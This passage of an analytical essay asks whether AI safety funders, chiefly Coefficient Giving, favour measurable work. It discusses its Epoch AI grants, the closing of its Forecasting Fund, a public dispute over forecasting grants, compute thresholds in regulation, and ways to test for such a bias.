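| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
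| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Protecting social systems from harm by AI |
| Packard Foundation | $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

These figures mix grants with plans and pledges and cover different periods, so they can't be meaningfully added up. Some of the work, such as Anthropic's research on economic impact, will produce plenty of numbers. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is too broad to include, because only part of it is for making society more resilient to AI, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records no AI safety grants from the foundation in 2025. Still, the table shows that work on institutions attracts funders, some of whom are willing to spend sums comparable to Epoch AI's.

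Coefficient Giving also issued a *Request for Proposals* specifically on AI governance, which covered technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international cooperation, law, and strategic analysis. Some work on tools and strategic analysis, such as tracking chips and estimating timelines, naturally produces numbers, but a study of liability law or of cooperation between governments need not. The foundation closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said it expected its governance grants to keep growing, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves.

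The call excluded governance work without major relevance to global catastrophe, so a proposal to study how AI affects local courts or trade unions would have had little chance, however good its statistics. A critic who sees few grants for such work might blame a bias towards what can be measured, but the funder's stated reason is that it cares most about catastrophes. That priority may itself depend on poorly supported forecasts, though people can worry about catastrophe without assigning it a number.

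The foundation first looked for a plausible way of reducing the risk, a good track record and sound judgement under uncertainty in an application. It did not ask applicants to estimate how much their project would reduce the probability of disaster. But it said it valued people who are "scope sensitive", meaning they give more weight to larger problems. This may favour applicants who are used to thinking in numbers, even when their subject is law.

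### Betting on a few large successes

Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving". It funded projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few would succeed well enough to make up for the rest. A funder that does this cannot wait for good data, because by the time the data exist, the opportunity is usually obvious to others.

Berger gives the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that some students ran on the side to prepare engineers for careers in AI safety. Its first full cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and says that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger describes the early AI grants as highly speculative. They are good evidence that the foundation will make grants without measurements, although he chose a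 successful example and now uses the programme's numbers to show that it worked.

This doctrine is difficult to test. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth $20 million. Each grant is worth $2 million on average, so the programme is good, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the true chance of success is only 4%, each grant is worth $0.8 million on average, less than it costs, and the chance that all ten fail is 66%. Ten failures are therefore only about twice as likely under the bad programme as under the good one, so a funder could continue a bad programme for years before the results showed that it was bad.

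Across its whole budget, Coefficient Giving seems willing to give large sums both to causes with good measurements and to causes without them. In 2026 it raised its planned support for the recommendations of GiveWell, which compares charities by estimates of the good they do per dollar, from $175 million to $1 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects the foundation to spend about the same amount on AI safety, where nobody can count the catastrophes that grants prevent. The foundation divides its money among several views of what matters, so this is not a clean comparison of two equally important subjects. Still, these sums make it look unlikely that the foundation overwhelmingly prefers causes it can measure.

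### Closing the Forecasting Fund

If Coefficient Giving had simply liked numbers, its Forecasting Fund should have been safe, because the fund aimed to get people to replace intuition with explicit probabilities. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also often forecast the results of their own grants to test and improve their judgement.

Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February 2026 that it was winding down its forecasting fund, which became inactive on 30 March. The foundation had planned grants of $8 million to $10 million under its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, but it then told applicants that it would support fewer projects than it had announced. Important forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as the one for AI, so the closure is partly a reorganisation.

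Seven months later the foundation gave Epoch AI more than twice what it had planned to spend on that forecasting call. The two decisions are consistent if the foundation distinguishes measurements from judgements expressed as numbers. Epoch AI mostly estimates things that exist, such as the size of a data centre, whereas a forecasting tournament collects judgements about events that may never happen. Hayek's warning applies mainly to measurements, because they can draw attention away from what nobody can measure.

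Forecasting can even work against that bias. Nobody can measure the strength of a future treaty on AI, but a forecaster can estimate the chance that governments will sign one and how much it would reduce some danger. The foundation's call asked for this kind of work, seeking forecasts that cannot rely wholly on large data sets and preferring estimates of a policy's effects to predictions that nobody could act on. The probabilities might well be falsely precise. But a funder that insisted on numbers and rejected any without good data behind them would be left with subjects like chip production, so a remedy for false precision could make measurability bias worse.

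### The dispute over forecasting grants

In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and had won money on other sites, so he stood to gain status if people valued forecasting skill. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year on the platform Metaculus.

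He thought that money should have produced results. Other causes had results such as hens moved out of cages, AI laws passed or nearly passed, and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity. He knew of no comparable case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. He thought forecasting resembled blockchain because its supporters had started with a tool and then looked for a problem. He suspected that they kept going because forecasting is an enjoyable game and part of their culture. He argued that hits-based giving did not excuse this, since a funder who takes that approach also has to drop the bets that fail.

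The chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute replied, disclosing his interest. He shared many of the concerns, but said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable systems require, advised senior American national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies. He could not publish most of the details because the work was confidential. The institute shows its case studies to its funders, who judge their value.

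Forecasters in the 2022 extinction tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the results showed that progress on those benchmarks would not settle the disagreement about risk. According to the chief executive, Open Philanthropy told the institute that these findings contributed to its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Many of the 2024 evaluation grants came from that call. This is the clearest public example of a forecast affecting AI safety grants, and the effect was more funding for measurement.

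The confidential cases cannot persuade outsiders, even if they are impressive. Forecasters recommend explicit probabilities because outsiders can check them, but here outsiders have to trust the people who produced the work and those who funded it. Abramovitch warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overestimate its value. Another reader objected that even proof of influence on company policies would not show that the policies had improved.

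The two sides also used different standards of success. The chief executive wanted people to compare his institute with think tanks and with organisations such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to trace. Abramovitch mostly gave examples that could be counted, and a good institute for international law might fail his test as badly as a forecasting platform. A funder who followed it strictly would develop the bias that critics complain of. But $100 million is a lot to spend without a single detailed public account of a decision that forecasting improved, and the chief executive admitted real uncertainty about whether the research would have enough impact. He asked funders to compare the results of such organisations more thoroughly, which seems the right response to both arguments.

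### Why computing power gets attention

Measurability bias is one explanation for the interest in computing power, but advocates of regulating it have their own reasons. Chips are physical objects that people can count, and a large data centre needs so much electricity and space that it is hard to hide. A few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Governments can also base rules on computing power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

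Computing power is useful to regulators partly because chips can be counted, whereas a country that wanted to regulate "dangerous intentions" at AI companies would have nothing comparable to inspect. A funder who cared only about effective rules would therefore still have a good reason to pay for counting chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's priorities fit this explanation. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund's backer Jaan Tallinn favours certification of data centres and controls built into hardware, but also liability laws, labelling requirements and committees that could veto an AI project.

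Epoch AI also has customers who are not philanthropists, including the investment firm Bridgewater, an electricity research institute, AI companies and government bodies such as the EU AI Office. It tries to charge them at least what an industry consultant would. Electricity planners and investors have no obvious reason to share a foundation's intellectual tastes, so their willingness to pay suggests the data are useful, though they might want different data than a regulator would.

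Computing power can become less useful as a basis for rules even if people still measure it accurately. If algorithms keep improving by roughly 200% a year, their recent rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with about a third as much a year later and a ninth as much after two years, without reaching the European threshold. Meanwhile, spending on training keeps rising, so more companies cross the threshold. Epoch AI describes how it might publish estimates of the number of developers a rule would cover, and points out that governments have to raise the threshold if they want to keep that number small. A higher threshold would exempt even more capable models.

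Regulators could then control what they can measure while the danger moves elsewhere. This would be the error Hayek described, repeated in policy, and it could happen even if the funders who paid for the measurements had chosen well.

### A comparison that could settle it

To tell whether funders favour subjects because their results can be measured or because computing power is useful in them, one needs subjects where only one of these is true. The examples in this table are illustrative.

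| | Governments or companies could attach a rule to it | No obvious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to count | Chips, data centres, training runs | Research papers about AI |
| Hard to count | A company board's power to stop a release | Trust between the heads of rival AI companies |

Funders with a measurability bias would give more to counting publications than to studying the powers of boards, even when they think both equally important, whereas funders who mainly want something to regulate would do the opposite. Grants for chips fit both explanations. The benchmark grants of 2024 are almost as ambiguous, because a test score is a measurement and a company can also promise to add safeguards once its system reaches a certain score.

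Even accurate totals by category would mislead. Tracking data centres around the world requires a team and a lot of data, while a legal scholar may need only a salary, so unequal grants could reflect unequal costs. One field may also have fewer good applicants. It would be better to compare how often a funder accepts proposals in each category that its reviewers rated equally important and equally likely to succeed. This requires data on rejected applications, which funders rarely publish.

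Even with this information, a moderate bias would be hard to detect. Suppose reviewers give the same rating to 100 proposals, half of which would produce numbers, and the funder accepts 30 of the 50 with numbers and 20 of the 50 without. The gap is 20 percentage points, but chance alone typically produces a gap of about 10 points with so few proposals. The result would be suggestive, but a bias half as large would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. A funder could run a cleaner test by giving two groups of reviewers the same proposal, with a numerical estimate of its benefits for one group and the same reasoning in words for the other, and seeing which group recommended more money.

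Neither method would catch a bias in how important the reviewers think a subject is. Berger's letter shows how numbers can influence that judgement. He had long doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues believed, and each year he half expected progress to slow. He now regards continued fast progress as the default, and his reasons include Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizons. The foundation's leaders are paying more attention to the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, and a staff member is building a team to prepare for it.

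Changing one's mind in response to a trend is a bias only if the funder gives less weight to equally good evidence that comes without a graph, such as a historian's account of how regulators lose control of an industry. Berger does not treat the trend lines as conclusive. He says in a footnote that expecting recent gains to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles. He also says the foundation spreads its AI grants over work that seems useful in many possible futures.

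Forecasts also influence grants less directly than critics tend to assume. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who wrote the foundation's best-known forecasts and models, all left in 2025. Berger regretted losing them but said he increasingly needed researchers who could turn such work into a plan for grants. He thought a good theoretical paper was still far from a funding plan.
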